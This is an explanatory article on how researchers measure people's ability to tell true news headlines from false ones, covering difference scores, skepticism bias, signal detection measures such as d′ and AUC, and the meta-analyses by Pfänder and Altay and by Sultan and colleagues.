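# News discernment: how well people tell true headlines from false ones, and how the gap is measured

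## What is news discernment, and how do experiments measure it?

News discernment is the degree to which people judge true news to be more accurate than false news. Psychologists and political scientists measure it by showing volunteers a mix of true and false headlines, one at a time, and asking how accurate each one is. The further a person rates the true headlines above the false ones, the higher their discernment. Someone who rates both kinds the same has no discernment, whether they believe every headline or none.

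Research on news discernment grew rapidly after the 2016 US presidential election, during which false political stories spread on social media. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, counted over 4,000 scientific articles on false news since then. They combined the results of 67 experimental papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found an average gap of 1.12 standard deviations between ratings of true and false news. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments (256,337 judgments by 11,561 people) to learn who judges headlines well. Both reviews draw on experiments that use the same procedure, which Sultan and colleagues call the news headline paradigm, or "headline task" for short.

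### A headline task from start to finish

Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) fully describe one such task in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*. They ran it on 12 March 2020 with American adults recruited through Lucid, which supplies survey respondents who match the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity and region. The final sample was 853 people, all of whom used Facebook or Twitter.

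The researchers obtained 15 false and 15 true headlines about COVID-19 through a partnership with the Harvard Global Health Institute. Fact-checking sites such as Snopes, or health and science sites such as the Mayo Clinic's, had debunked the false ones. The true ones came from mainstream news outlets. After the study, the researchers noticed that one "false" headline, about bats as the source of the virus, was more misleading or unverified than untrue. They kept it because the results were the same without it.

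Each participant saw the headlines in random order, formatted as Facebook posts with a picture, a headline and a lede (the opening sentence of a news story). For each post, participants answered yes or no to the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the claim in the above headline accurate?" The order of the two buttons varied from person to person, so that a habit of clicking the first one would not favour either answer. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the true headlines again and identified them as true.

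Other headline tasks differ from this one in almost every detail. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay collected, the median number of headlines per participant was 18, with a range of 2 to 240. Some researchers show only the headline, while others add a picture or both a picture and a lede. Some also name the outlet. Most false items come from fact-checking sites. Pfänder and Altay excluded studies in which the researchers had invented the false news, except for two papers in which an AI system trained on real news had generated it.

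The choice of headlines can affect an experiment's results. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, warn that researchers' own biases can easily influence which headlines they choose. They recommend a pretest, in which a separate group of people rates the candidate headlines beforehand, and they publish their own pretest of 224 headlines. Researchers also use pretests to establish which party a headline favours, so that they can later compare how Republicans and Democrats judge headlines that favour their party and headlines that don't.

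Studies also differ in their answer scales. Many use yes/no answers or a 4-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", while others use 6 or 7 points, for instance from "definitely fake" to "definitely real". Of these, only the 7-point scale has a neutral middle answer. Some researchers ask whether a headline is credible, trustworthy, reliable or manipulative instead of whether it is accurate. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* (Bryanov and Vziatysheva, 2021) reviewed 26 articles and found that researchers often gave different names to much the same quantity, which makes their results hard to compare.

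### Why belief in false news is not enough

The usual score is a subtraction:

discernment = mean rating of true headlines − mean rating of false headlines

With yes/no answers, each mean is the share of "yes" answers. A participant who accepts 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. One who accepts 9 of 15 true headlines and 12 of 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 that random guessing would score on average. With a rating scale, the score is in scale points.

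Measuring discernment requires both true and false headlines, though many researchers have measured only belief in false ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that a low score on false headlines alone has two possible causes. The participant may have recognized that those headlines were false, or may distrust all news. A person who rejects all 30 headlines in the COVID-19 task would get a perfect score on the false half without telling true from false. The same problem affects tests of remedies. If a warning label lowers belief in false and true headlines by the same amount, discernment has not changed, but a researcher who measures only the false ones will report a success.

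Guay and colleagues add two substantive reasons to include true news. First, disbelieving a true report often amounts to holding a false belief. For example, someone who rejects accurate news that a vaccine works may well conclude that it doesn't. Second, true news is far more plentiful than false news on social media, so an experiment without it leaves out most of what people judge there. They also acknowledge that subtracting belief in false news from belief in true news treats the benefit of believing one true item as equal to the harm of believing one false item. Researchers who prefer a different weighting should choose it before seeing the data. Whatever the weights, Guay and colleagues advise looking at the true and false ratings separately as well, because a change in either can change discernment.

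Discernment also differs from willingness to share, though people readily confuse the two. In the COVID-19 study, Pennycook and colleagues asked a second, randomly chosen group whether they would consider sharing each post. The gap between true and false headlines was less than a fifth as large in this group as in the group asked about accuracy.

General trust in the media can raise or lower ratings of true and false items together. Pennycook and Rand, in *The Psychology of Fake News*, therefore distinguish discernment from overall belief, the average of the ratings of true and false news. Two people can differ greatly in overall belief but have the same discernment.

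General knowledge is closer to discernment, because people draw on it when they judge headlines. Participants in the COVID-19 study also took a 17-question science quiz, with items such as the false statement "Lasers work by focusing sound waves." Those who scored higher believed the false headlines less and the true headlines more, but the relation was too weak for such a quiz to replace the headline task. A score one standard deviation higher went with a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations in each direction.

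### The same gap with opposite errors

Two groups can have the same discernment score but make different mistakes. Pfänder and Altay show this with two imaginary studies. In study A, participants accept 50% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones. In study B, they accept 80% of the true and 50% of the false. The gap is 30 percentage points in both. Participants in study A are good at rejecting false news but no better than chance on true news, and the reverse holds in study B.

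To capture the difference, Pfänder and Altay compute an error for each kind of news, meaning the distance between the actual ratings and the best possible ones. The best possible result is to accept 100% of true headlines and 0% of false headlines. In study A the error on true news is therefore 50 points and the error on false news 20. They then define:

skepticism bias = error on true news − error on false news

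This gives +30 points for study A (50 − 20) and −30 for study B (20 − 50). A positive value means people doubt true news more than they believe false news, and a negative value means the reverse, which is called a credulity bias.

The same calculation works for rating scales once researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. When Pfänder and Altay did this for their own data, without weighting studies by size, the mean rating was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Discernment is then 0.24, the errors are 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news, and the skepticism bias is a slight 0.04. The bias equals 1 minus the sum of the two means, so it is higher when people believe less overall.

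The ends of the rating scale must be equally strong, as "true" and "false" are. "Not at all accurate" is more extreme than "very accurate", so on a scale with those ends it is less clear where the ideal answers lie. About a quarter of the results in Pfänder and Altay's collection come from scales with this kind of mild imbalance, though they found no significant effect of it on the bias.

### Signal detection: d′ and c

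Signal detection theory is a second way to separate ability from a general leaning toward answering "true" or "false". Researchers first used it in studies of perception to measure how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, and psychologists later applied it to memory. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue for applying it to headlines.

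Every yes/no judgment has one of four outcomes. If the headline is true, the answer "accurate" is a hit and "not accurate" is a miss. If the headline is false, "accurate" is a false alarm and "not accurate" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of true headlines that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false headlines that the same person accepts. From these two rates come two measures:

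d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The measure d′, pronounced "d prime", is sensitivity, or how well a person tells true headlines from false ones. The criterion measures response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the headline. The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies. Half the area lies below the centre, so 50% becomes 0. Similarly, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

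| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted (hits) | 50% | 80% |
| False headlines accepted (false alarms) | 20% | 50% |
| Discernment, in percentage points | 30 | 30 |
| Skepticism bias, in percentage points | +30 | −30 |
| z(hits) | 0 | 0.84 |
| z(false alarms) | −0.84 | 0 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| c | +0.42 | −0.42 |

The theory behind the formulas can be drawn as a line running from "seems false" to "seems true". The true headlines form a bell curve along the line, and the false headlines form another that sits somewhat further to the left and overlaps the first. The distance between the two peaks is d′. Each person sets a threshold somewhere on the line and accepts every headline to the right of it. The position of that threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is c. In study A the threshold is at the peak of the true headlines, so people accept only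 half of them. In study B it is at the peak of the false headlines, so people accept half of those. The two studies therefore have the same d′ and differ only in c.

With yes/no answers, c and the skepticism bias always have the same sign, because both are positive exactly when misses are more frequent than false alarms. Sensitivity and the simple difference of means also agree in this example, but only because its numbers are symmetrical, and they can disagree in other cases.

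The common version of this method assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. The formula also fails when a participant accepts every true headline, because a hit rate of 100% corresponds to an infinite z. A standard correction replaces the 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of true headlines, so a participant who accepts all 15 true headlines gets a hit rate of about 97%.

Researchers first have to convert ratings on a longer scale into yes/no answers. On a 4-point scale, 1 and 2 count as "not accurate" and 3 and 4 as "accurate". On scales with a middle answer, that answer fits neither category. Sultan and colleagues left these scales out, while *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a planned reanalysis, would keep them and discard the middle answers. The calculation also requires individual participants' answers. Pfänder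 and Altay had only averages for many of their studies, so they relied on the skepticism bias in their main analysis.

The sign of the response bias means different things in different papers, so readers who compare them should check it. With the formula above, a positive c means a leaning towards "false". Sultan and colleagues report a positive number for a leaning towards "true", because they estimate the bias with a regression that predicts the answer "true", and the baseline of that regression equals minus c. The sign also flips if a researcher treats false news as the signal, so that a hit means catching a fake, although d′ stays the same. Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, examine the strength of the leaning regardless of its direction, which they call absolute response bias. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation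 and Why?*, use "truth sensitivity" for what Sultan and colleagues call discrimination ability, and "acceptance threshold" for response bias.

### Putting many studies on one scale

A gap of one point means a great deal on a 4-point scale and rather less on a 7-point scale. To compare them, researchers divide the gap by the spread of the ratings. The result is Cohen's d, a standardised difference:

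d = (mean for true news − mean for false news) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Suppose true headlines average 3.0 and false ones 2.2 on a 4-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 0.8-point gap equals one standard deviation, so d is 1. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 84% of those for false headlines fall below the average for true headlines.

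Cohen's d and d′ are different quantities despite their similar names. For yes/no answers, the standard deviation used in Cohen's d can be calculated from the percentages alone. In studies A and B it is about 0.45, so d is roughly 0.66, while d′ is 0.84.

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. Pfänder and Altay averaged 303 standardised gaps from 195 samples, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Some gaps came from the same participants, for instance one for headlines that suited their politics and one for headlines that did not, so the model had to account for this overlap. Sultan and colleagues instead fitted one model to the raw answers from all the studies, a method called individual participant data meta-analysis. Assembling the data takes far more work, but the analyst can then compute d′ and c in the same way for every study and test how they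 vary with a participant's age or politics.

The measured gap varies between studies, partly by chance, because each study has a limited number of participants and headlines. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond chance, which arises because the true gap differs between studies. Pfänder and Altay therefore used a random-effects model, which assumes a range of true gaps and estimates their average. In their data, sampling error accounted for 0.03% of the variance in the gaps. That share is so small partly because they counted every rating as an observation, and a study with tens of thousands of ratings has very little sampling error. Because the true gaps vary, the average may be known very precisely and still be a poor guide to the gap in the next study.

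## How large is the gap between true and false headlines?

In the studies that Pfänder and Altay collected, people rated true headlines higher than false ones by about a quarter of the answer scale. In the American experiments that Sultan and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged about two in three headlines correctly, compared with the one in two expected from guessing.

Pfänder and Altay predicted a gap between true and false headlines because they thought headlines offer better clues than a liar's words and manner. The outlets that people trust least publish more false news, and false stories tend to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true ones. Researchers also had some reason to expect a smaller gap, or none, because people do no better than chance at detecting lies, where most of the signs they go by are unreliable. In a survey of 150 misinformation experts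 that Pfänder and Altay cite, 53% agreed that people can tell truth from falsehood and 25% disagreed.

### How Pfänder and Altay found their studies

Pfänder and Altay first searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and Google Scholar in March 2023. Reviewers of their manuscript pointed out that the search terms did not include "misinformation" or "disinformation", so the pair ran a wider search a year later. The two searches produced 6,512 documents, excluding duplicates. Most were irrelevant, and Pfänder and Altay rejected 6,248 on their titles alone. Of the remaining 264, 47 qualified. They found another 20 through citations, Twitter and papers already on their computers.

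To qualify, a paper had to meet six conditions:

1. It contained original data, whether published or not. If several papers used the same data, Pfänder and Altay kept only one.
2. It measured how accurate people thought the news was, or something close to this, such as credibility.
3. It did so for both true and false news.
4. The news items were real, so the researchers had not made up the false ones or altered the true ones.
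5. The means and standard deviations were available from the paper, from public data or from its authors.
6. It had a neutral control group.

Many of these experiments tested remedies, such as warning labels or media literacy lessons. Under the sixth condition, the meta-analysis leaves out everyone who received a remedy, so its result describes how people judge headlines without help.

Pfänder and Altay made a few exceptions to their selection rules. They accepted the two papers with AI-written false news and one with false news written by journalists. They also rejected a Portuguese study because four of its five possible answers were on the "credible" side. Excluding that study removed strong support for their other hypothesis, that people doubt true news more than they believe false news.

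The 67 papers cover 2,167 different news items. The participants came from 40 countries, but 54% were in Europe and 34% in the United States, with only 6% in Asia and 2% in Africa. American samples supplied 184 of the 303 estimates of the gap. The average therefore mostly reflects Americans and Europeans who take part in online studies.

### The average gap

Before they could combine the estimates, Pfänder and Altay needed to know how precise each one was. In nearly all the studies the same people rated both true and false headlines, and for these they calculated the standard error of d as:

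SE = √[2(1 − r)/n + d²/(2n)]

Here n is the number of ratings and r is the correlation between ratings of true and false news. Few papers report this correlation, so Pfänder and Altay computed it wherever they had the raw answers and used the average, 0.26, for every study.

They then fitted a model with three levels. The lowest level is the sampling error in each estimate. The middle level covers differences between estimates from the same sample, for instance when the same people judged new headlines in a later survey, and accounts for 8% of the variance. The top level covers differences between samples and accounts for 92%, so estimates from the same people tended to be alike.

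Results vary between samples far more than sampling error would explain, so the model gives the studies almost equal weight. A study with 30,000 participants counts for little more than one with 500.

Across 303 estimates, the average d was 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.22. Estimates from single studies often fall far outside that interval. Of the 303 estimates, 298 were positive, and the average was positive in every country.

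Only three of those 298 positive estimates have a confidence interval that includes zero. This count makes the individual studies look more certain than they are, because the standard error formula treats every answer as if it came from a different person. Eighteen answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from 18 people. If n were the number of people instead of answers, a study with 18 headlines would have a standard error about four times as large. The interval around 1.12 would hardly change, because it depends mainly on how much the samples differ.

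By a common rule of thumb in psychology, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Meta Analyses*, a set of teaching slides by Pfänder, gives these values with the warning that they depend a lot on the subject. On the common 4-point scale, the raw means of 0.60 and 0.36 would be about 2.8 and 2.1, so the average true headline is just below "somewhat accurate" (3) and the average false one is just above "not very accurate" (2).

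### Could missing studies have inflated the average?

Journals may prefer striking results, and if small studies with weak results remain unpublished, the average published effect will be too high. The usual sign is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Egger's regression test checks for this pattern by fitting a line through the effect sizes plotted against their standard errors. Using this test, Pfänder and Altay found larger discernment gaps in the less precise studies.

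They doubt that publication bias is the cause. Their best argument is that most of the original researchers were studying what changes discernment, so a small gap in the control group gave them no reason to leave the study unpublished. Even the smaller studies had enough data to detect a much weaker gap, so they would have had a significant result to publish anyway. The most precise estimates also differ widely, which suggests that most of the spread comes from real differences between studies.

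Egger's test is also prone to false alarms when the effect is a standardised difference, because the formula for the standard error contains d itself. If two studies have the same number of ratings and r is 0.26, the standard error is 47% larger for a d of 2 than for a d of 0.5. Large gaps therefore look less precise, and the line slopes even if every study has been published.

Pfänder and Altay also checked for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05. If this were common, many results would fall just under 0.05. In fact, 99.3% of the significant discernment results had a p-value of about 0.01 or less. But this check could hardly have turned out otherwise, because the studies collected so many ratings. In a study with 482 participants and 18 headlines each, the medians in the collection, a gap as small as 0.04 standard deviations is significant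 at the 0.01 level if every rating counts as an observation. The argument about motive is more convincing. The collection also does not depend on journals alone, since 20 of the 67 papers had not been peer reviewed.

### How many people can tell the difference?

Most participants rated true headlines higher on average than false ones, so the average gap doesn't come from just a few excellent judges while everyone else guesses. Pfänder and Altay calculated a discernment score for each person in the 22 papers for which they had the raw answers, a total of 813,517 ratings by 42,074 people. The score was positive for 79.92% of participants, exactly zero for 7.72% and negative for 12.36%.

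A negative score does not prove that a person is systematically misled. These participants rated about 19 headlines each, so luck affects the scores considerably. By a rough calculation, someone who answers yes or no to 10 true and 10 false headlines by tossing a coin has a 41% chance of a positive score, an 18% chance of zero and a 41% chance of a negative score. Someone who accepts each true headline with a probability of 68% and each false one with a probability of 33% has just over a 90% chance of a positive score and about a 3% chance of a negative one.

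The real figures lie between the two cases. Far too many people have positive scores for everyone to be guessing. But more people have negative scores than luck would produce if everyone were as good as the second person, whose accuracy is close to the average in Sultan and colleagues' data. Some participants must be worse judges than others or have received harder headlines.

### Two headlines in three

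Sultan and colleagues set narrower limits. They searched three databases for work up to November 2022 and asked researchers for unpublished data. Their 4,666 search results yielded 21 articles containing the 31 experiments. All participants were adults in the United States, judging headlines in English. They excluded experiments that told people immediately whether they were right, and data from participants who also had to say whether they would share each headline. Because they classed people as Democrats or Republicans, they left out Independents, a sizable minority of Americans.

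Participants correctly judged 68.51% of the true headlines and 67.24% of the false ones, or 67.87% overall. Someone who saw 10 of each would judge about seven of the true headlines and three of the false ones to be true. Almost all the experiments used equal numbers of true and false headlines, so a person who always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

Sultan and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity from these percentages. They estimated it from the individual answers with a regression model, which in simplified form is:

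P(answer "true") = Φ(b₀ + b₁V + …)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a point on the bell curve back into a proportion. V is +½ for a true headline and −½ for a false one, so b₁ is the difference between z(hits) and z(false alarms), which is d′. The dots stand for the rest of the model, which includes age, politics and other traits, and adjustments for each study, participant and headline. These adjustments allow for, for example, a participant who accepts almost everything or a headline that sounds plausible to almost everyone.

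The Bayesian model gives a probability distribution for d′ with a mean of 1.19. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.03 and 1.36 (the 95% credible interval). A person with a d′ of 1.19 and no leaning towards either answer would judge 72% of headlines correctly.

That is more than the 68% participants achieved. Calculating d′ from the pooled percentages also gives a lower value. The hit rate of 68.51% has a z of 0.48 and the false-alarm rate of 32.76% has a z of −0.45, so d′ is about 0.93.

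The two values differ because averaging percentages and then converting to z gives a different result from averaging the z-values themselves. Suppose that 95% of people accept one true headline and 50% accept another. The z-values are 1.64 and 0, and their average is 0.82, which corresponds to 79%. The average of the two percentages is 72.5%, which corresponds to a z of 0.60. Near 0% and 100%, a small change in percentage makes a large change in z, so averaging the percentages first pulls the result towards zero. Pooling people with different thresholds has the same effect.

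Sultan and colleagues' model separates these differences before estimating d′. Its estimate of 1.19 is for an average person judging headlines of average plausibility in an average study, while 0.93 is for all people and all headlines pooled together. The observed 68% is the better guide to how often a randomly chosen participant will be right about a randomly chosen headline.

### Why 1.12 and 1.19 are not comparable

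Pfänder and Altay's d of 1.12 looks very close to Sultan and colleagues' d′ of 1.19, but the closeness is no evidence that the two reviews agree. The unit of Cohen's d is the spread of the ratings, whereas the unit of d′ is the width of the bell curves in signal detection theory. Sultan and colleagues' data give a different number for each measure:

| Measure of the gap in Sultan and colleagues' data | Value |
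|---|---|
| Difference in "true" answers | 36 percentage points |
| Cohen's d, calculated from single yes/no answers | 0.77 |
| d′, calculated from the pooled percentages | 0.93 |
| d′ for an average person and headline, from the model | 1.19 |

Dividing the 36-point gap in Sultan and colleagues' data by 0.47, the standard deviation of single yes/no answers at these percentages, gives 0.77. This is well below Pfänder and Altay's 1.12, although their gap on the raw scale is smaller, at 24 points.

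The raw gap is wider partly because Sultan and colleagues converted all rating scales to yes/no answers, which discards how confident people are. If a participant rates every true headline "somewhat accurate" and every false one "not very accurate", these answers are 0.67 and 0.33 on a 4-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.33. After conversion they become 1 and 0, a gap of 1. Sultan and colleagues' data also come entirely from the United States, where Pfänder and Altay found a somewhat larger gap than elsewhere.

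A fair comparison would also need d′ from raw answers for the other countries. Pfänder and Altay repeated their analysis with d′ and c for the studies with raw data, and their main findings held. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) describes a later project in which they calculate d′ separately for the treatment and control groups of each experiment. That project is meant to measure how much interventions change discernment, so it will not directly update the figure of 1.12.

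### Which standard deviation?

Cohen's d is also ambiguous because "the standard deviation of the ratings" can mean the spread of all the individual ratings or the spread of participants' averages, calculated separately for true and false headlines. Averages vary less than individual ratings because a person's unusually high rating of one headline partly cancels an unusually low rating of another.

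The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that single ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.34. A gap of 0.24 then gives a d of 0.7. Suppose also that a quarter of the variance comes from stable differences between people, and that each person rates nine true and nine false headlines. Averaging leaves the stable quarter as it is and divides the rest by nine:

0.34 × √(0.25 + 0.75/9) ≈ 0.20

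With this standard deviation, the same gap gives a d of 1.2. If everyone rated 18 headlines of each kind, d would rise to 1.3 without anyone getting better at judging news.

In the COVID-19 study by Pennycook and colleagues, one of the 67 papers, the choice of standard deviation changes d considerably. Participants accepted an average of 65% of the true headlines and 33% of the false ones, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.28. These must be standard deviations of participants' averages, because single yes/no answers with the same percentages have a standard deviation of about 0.47. The d is 1.27 when calculated from the averages and 0.68 when calculated from the single answers.

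Pfänder and Altay do not specify which kind of standard deviation they used in their article. They took the figures directly from 21 papers, calculated them from raw data for 31 and got them from the researchers behind the other 15, so the collection may well contain both kinds. In his slides, *Meta Analyses*, Pfänder uses the standard deviation of single ratings. He compares a gap of 0.70 on a 4-point scale with one of 0.92 on a 7-point scale. Once both are standardised, the first is larger by 0.28 standard deviations.

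The overall results suggest that many of the figures were based on participants' averages. Dividing the raw gap of 0.24 by the d of 1.12 gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.21, which is low for single ratings. This check is rough because the raw means are unweighted and dividing one average by another doesn't generally give the average of the individual ratios.

If that is right, 1.12 overstates how clearly individual ratings of true and false headlines differ. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.12 means that 87% of the ratings of false headlines fall below the average for true ones, compared with 76% for a d of 0.7.

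Pfänder and Altay also changed their standardised measure after registering their plan. They had intended to divide the gap by the standard deviation of the difference between a person's ratings of true and false news, but switched to Cohen's d because it is easier to interpret and follows the guidelines of Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for systematic reviews. They report that the alternatives gave similar results. With their average correlation of 0.26 between true and false ratings, a d of 1.12 would be about 0.92 on the original measure, which is still large by the usual rule of thumb. The choice of divisor does not affect the raw gap of 0.24.

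## Is a difference between average ratings a sound measure?

Even the raw gap of 0.24 depends on how people use the answer scale. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) argue that this is a serious flaw. Two groups can be equally good at telling true headlines from false ones and still get very different scores, so researchers may mistake a change in rating habits for a change in discernment.

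A person's rating depends on how true the headline seems to them and on where they place the boundaries between the points of the scale, such as how true a headline must seem to get a 6 instead of a 5. Higham once had the same problem when marking student essays. In Canada, where he began his career, the average undergraduate essay got about 70%. When he moved to the UK and kept to that standard, his marks were far too high, because 70% is a first-class mark there. He marked the essays again, aiming for an average of about 62%. This moved the boundaries between marks without changing his view of which essays were good and which were poor.

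### The same ability, three different scores

Subtraction does not solve the problem, as Higham and colleagues show with a worked example. When people become stricter, their ratings of true and false headlines can fall by different amounts, which changes the difference between the averages.

They use the two bell curves of signal detection theory and place the peak for true headlines one standard deviation to the right of the peak for false ones. A 7-point scale needs six boundaries along the line. Headlines below the lowest boundary get a 1, those between the lowest and the next get a 2, and so on up to 7. In the first case, the boundaries are one standard deviation apart and centred on the midpoint between the peaks. Multiplying each scale point by the share of true headlines that receive it gives their average rating:

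1 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.021 + 3 × 0.136 + 4 × 0.341 + 5 × 0.341 + 6 × 0.136 + 7 × 0.023 ≈ 4.50

The false headlines average 3.50, so the difference is about 1. Higham and colleagues then move the boundaries without changing the curves. In the second case, people are cautious and rarely give high ratings. In the third, the boundaries are clustered around the midpoint, so people mostly answer 1 or 7.

| | Evenly spread | Cautious | Mostly 1s and 7s |
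|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of true headlines | 4.499 | 2.748 | 5.090 |
| Mean rating of false headlines | 3.501 | 1.564 | 2.910 |
| Difference score | 0.997 | 1.184 | 2.180 |
| AUC | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.738 |

The difference score more than doubles, although the curves overlap equally in all three cases. The area under the curve (AUC) hardly changes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half.

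The difference score changes because each boundary works like the threshold in a yes/no task. A person's average rating on a 7-point scale equals 1 plus the share of headlines above each of the six boundaries, so:

difference score = sum, over the six boundaries, of (share of true headlines above it − share of false headlines above it)

When the peaks are one standard deviation apart, a boundary midway between them adds 0.38 to this sum. A boundary far from the midpoint adds almost nothing, because nearly all headlines of both kinds lie on the same side of it. In the first case, the two outermost boundaries add 0.02 each. In the third case, all six boundaries are close to the midpoint, and the sum approaches its maximum of 2.30.

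Higham and colleagues say caution raised the difference from 0.997 to 1.184, but their averages fit boundaries that are also half as far apart as in the first case. The same shift with the original spacing would have lowered the difference slightly, to 0.96. Caution can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether it moves the boundaries towards the midpoint or away from it.

### From ratings to an ROC curve

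Higham and colleagues recommend the AUC because it uses only the order of the ratings, so a scale from 0 to 6 gives the same result as one from 1 to 7. The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many true and false headlines a person would accept at every possible level of strictness.

Suppose someone rates 10 true and 10 false headlines on a 4-point scale. The analyst first counts only a rating of 4 as "accurate", then 3 and 4, and so on:

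| Ratings counted as "accurate" | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 or 4 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Any | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Each row becomes a point on a graph, with the share of false headlines on the horizontal axis and the share of true ones on the vertical. Straight lines join the points, starting from the bottom left corner. Guessing produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and rating every true headline above every false one produces an area of 1. In this example the area is 0.735.

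Comparing every true headline with every false one gives the same number. The true headline has the higher rating in 63 of the 100 pairs, and the two tie in 21. Counting each tie as half gives (63 + 10.5)/100, or 0.735. If this person became stricter, the points would move towards the bottom left but stay on much the same curve.

The AUC in Higham and colleagues' example still varies by 0.019. The area under a smooth curve would be 0.760, but straight lines between a few points cut off part of it, and how much they cut off depends on where the points are. From pure guessing to perfect judgment, the difference score can rise by 6 points and the AUC by 0.5. The difference score varies by 20% of its range and the AUC by 4%, a ratio of about five. Higham and colleagues give a ratio of more than 62 because they compare scale points directly with an area.

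The two measures can also disagree in real data. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden had 1,216 people rate social media posts before and after playing Bad News, a game meant to help them resist misinformation. Ratings of false posts fell more than ratings of true ones, so the difference score rose. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the ratings and found no significant change in the average AUC, which went from 0.82 to 0.83, but the players had become clearly more cautious.

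### What d′ takes for granted

With yes/no answers there is only one boundary, but the difference score and d′ can still give different results. The group in study A accepts 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, a gap of 30 points, and has a d′ of 0.84. A second group that accepts 35% and 5% has the same gap, but its d′ is 1.26.

According to signal detection theory, the second group is better at judging headlines. If the first group merely became stricter until it accepted 35% of true headlines, it would still accept 11% of false ones, and its gap would shrink to 24 points. Accepting only 5% of false headlines takes greater ability, which the difference score does not reflect.

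This conclusion depends on the shape of the curves. *How to measure metacognition* explains that d′ is independent of response bias if both distributions are normal and have the same variance. But suppose the curve for true headlines is 2.1 times as wide as the one for false headlines, perhaps because some true news is very familiar and some sounds absurd. Then a single group could produce both pairs of percentages just by moving its threshold, and the rise in d′ would be an artefact. A difference in width that large is extreme, but smaller ones distort d′ in the same way.

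Another possibility is that people either know the answer or guess. Suppose they recognise 30% of the true headlines as true and 30% of the false ones as false, and guess about the rest. If they answer "accurate" on 29% of their guesses, they accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. If they do so on 7% of their guesses, the figures are 35% and 5%. In this model the 30-point difference is the share of headlines they know, and d′ wrongly indicates a change in ability. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting false alarms from hits assumes a threshold model of this kind.

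Ratings allow researchers to test the assumptions behind d′. They convert each point on the ROC curve to z-scores, as the analysis in *Forgetting in visual working memory* does for a memory task. If the underlying distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line:

z(hits) = b + k × z(false alarms)

If the curves are also equally wide, the slope k is 1 and b equals d′. A slope below 1 means the curve for true headlines is wider. With yes/no answers, each group supplies only one point, and a line of any slope can pass through it.

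When k differs from 1, researchers can use a less common measure, d_a, which divides the distance between the peaks by an average of the two widths:

d_a = b × √[2/(1 + k²)]

Levi and colleagues tested several measures of sensitivity on thousands of simulated memory experiments. Each experiment compared two conditions with the same true sensitivity but different response biases, so a sound measure should have shown a significant difference only about 5% of the time. They generated the answers from several models, including bell curves of equal and unequal width and a model in which people either know the answer or guess. Differences in bias showed up as false differences in sensitivity with hits minus false alarms, d′ and the area under an ROC curve drawn with straight lines (AUC), but far less with d_a.

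Larger studies reduce random error but not this distortion, so they make a false difference more likely to be statistically significant. In the reanalysis of Bad News, the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUC ran from −0.01 to 0.02. An artefact of 0.019, as in Higham and colleagues' example, would have been significant with an interval that narrow.

Levi and colleagues simulated recognition memory tasks, in which people say whether they have seen an item before. They expect their conclusions to apply to other tasks in which people classify one item at a time, and judging headlines is one such task. How badly each measure performs with headlines depends on the shape of the curves for headlines, which may differ from the shape for remembered words.

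### Too few headlines per person

Signal detection measures need many answers, but the median headline task has 18 headlines. After the standard correction for perfect scores, someone who judges every headline correctly gets a d′ of 3.2 if the task has nine true and nine false headlines, and 3.7 if it has 15 of each.

The effect is greater in very short tests. Participants in *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* judged four true and two false items, so a person's score on false news could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On average they recognised 79.2% of the false items and 47.2% of the true ones. Converting these percentages directly gives a d′ of about 0.74, but the published value is 0.33. Correcting each participant's score before averaging would account for nearly all of the difference, because with two items the correction lowers a score of 100% to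 75%.

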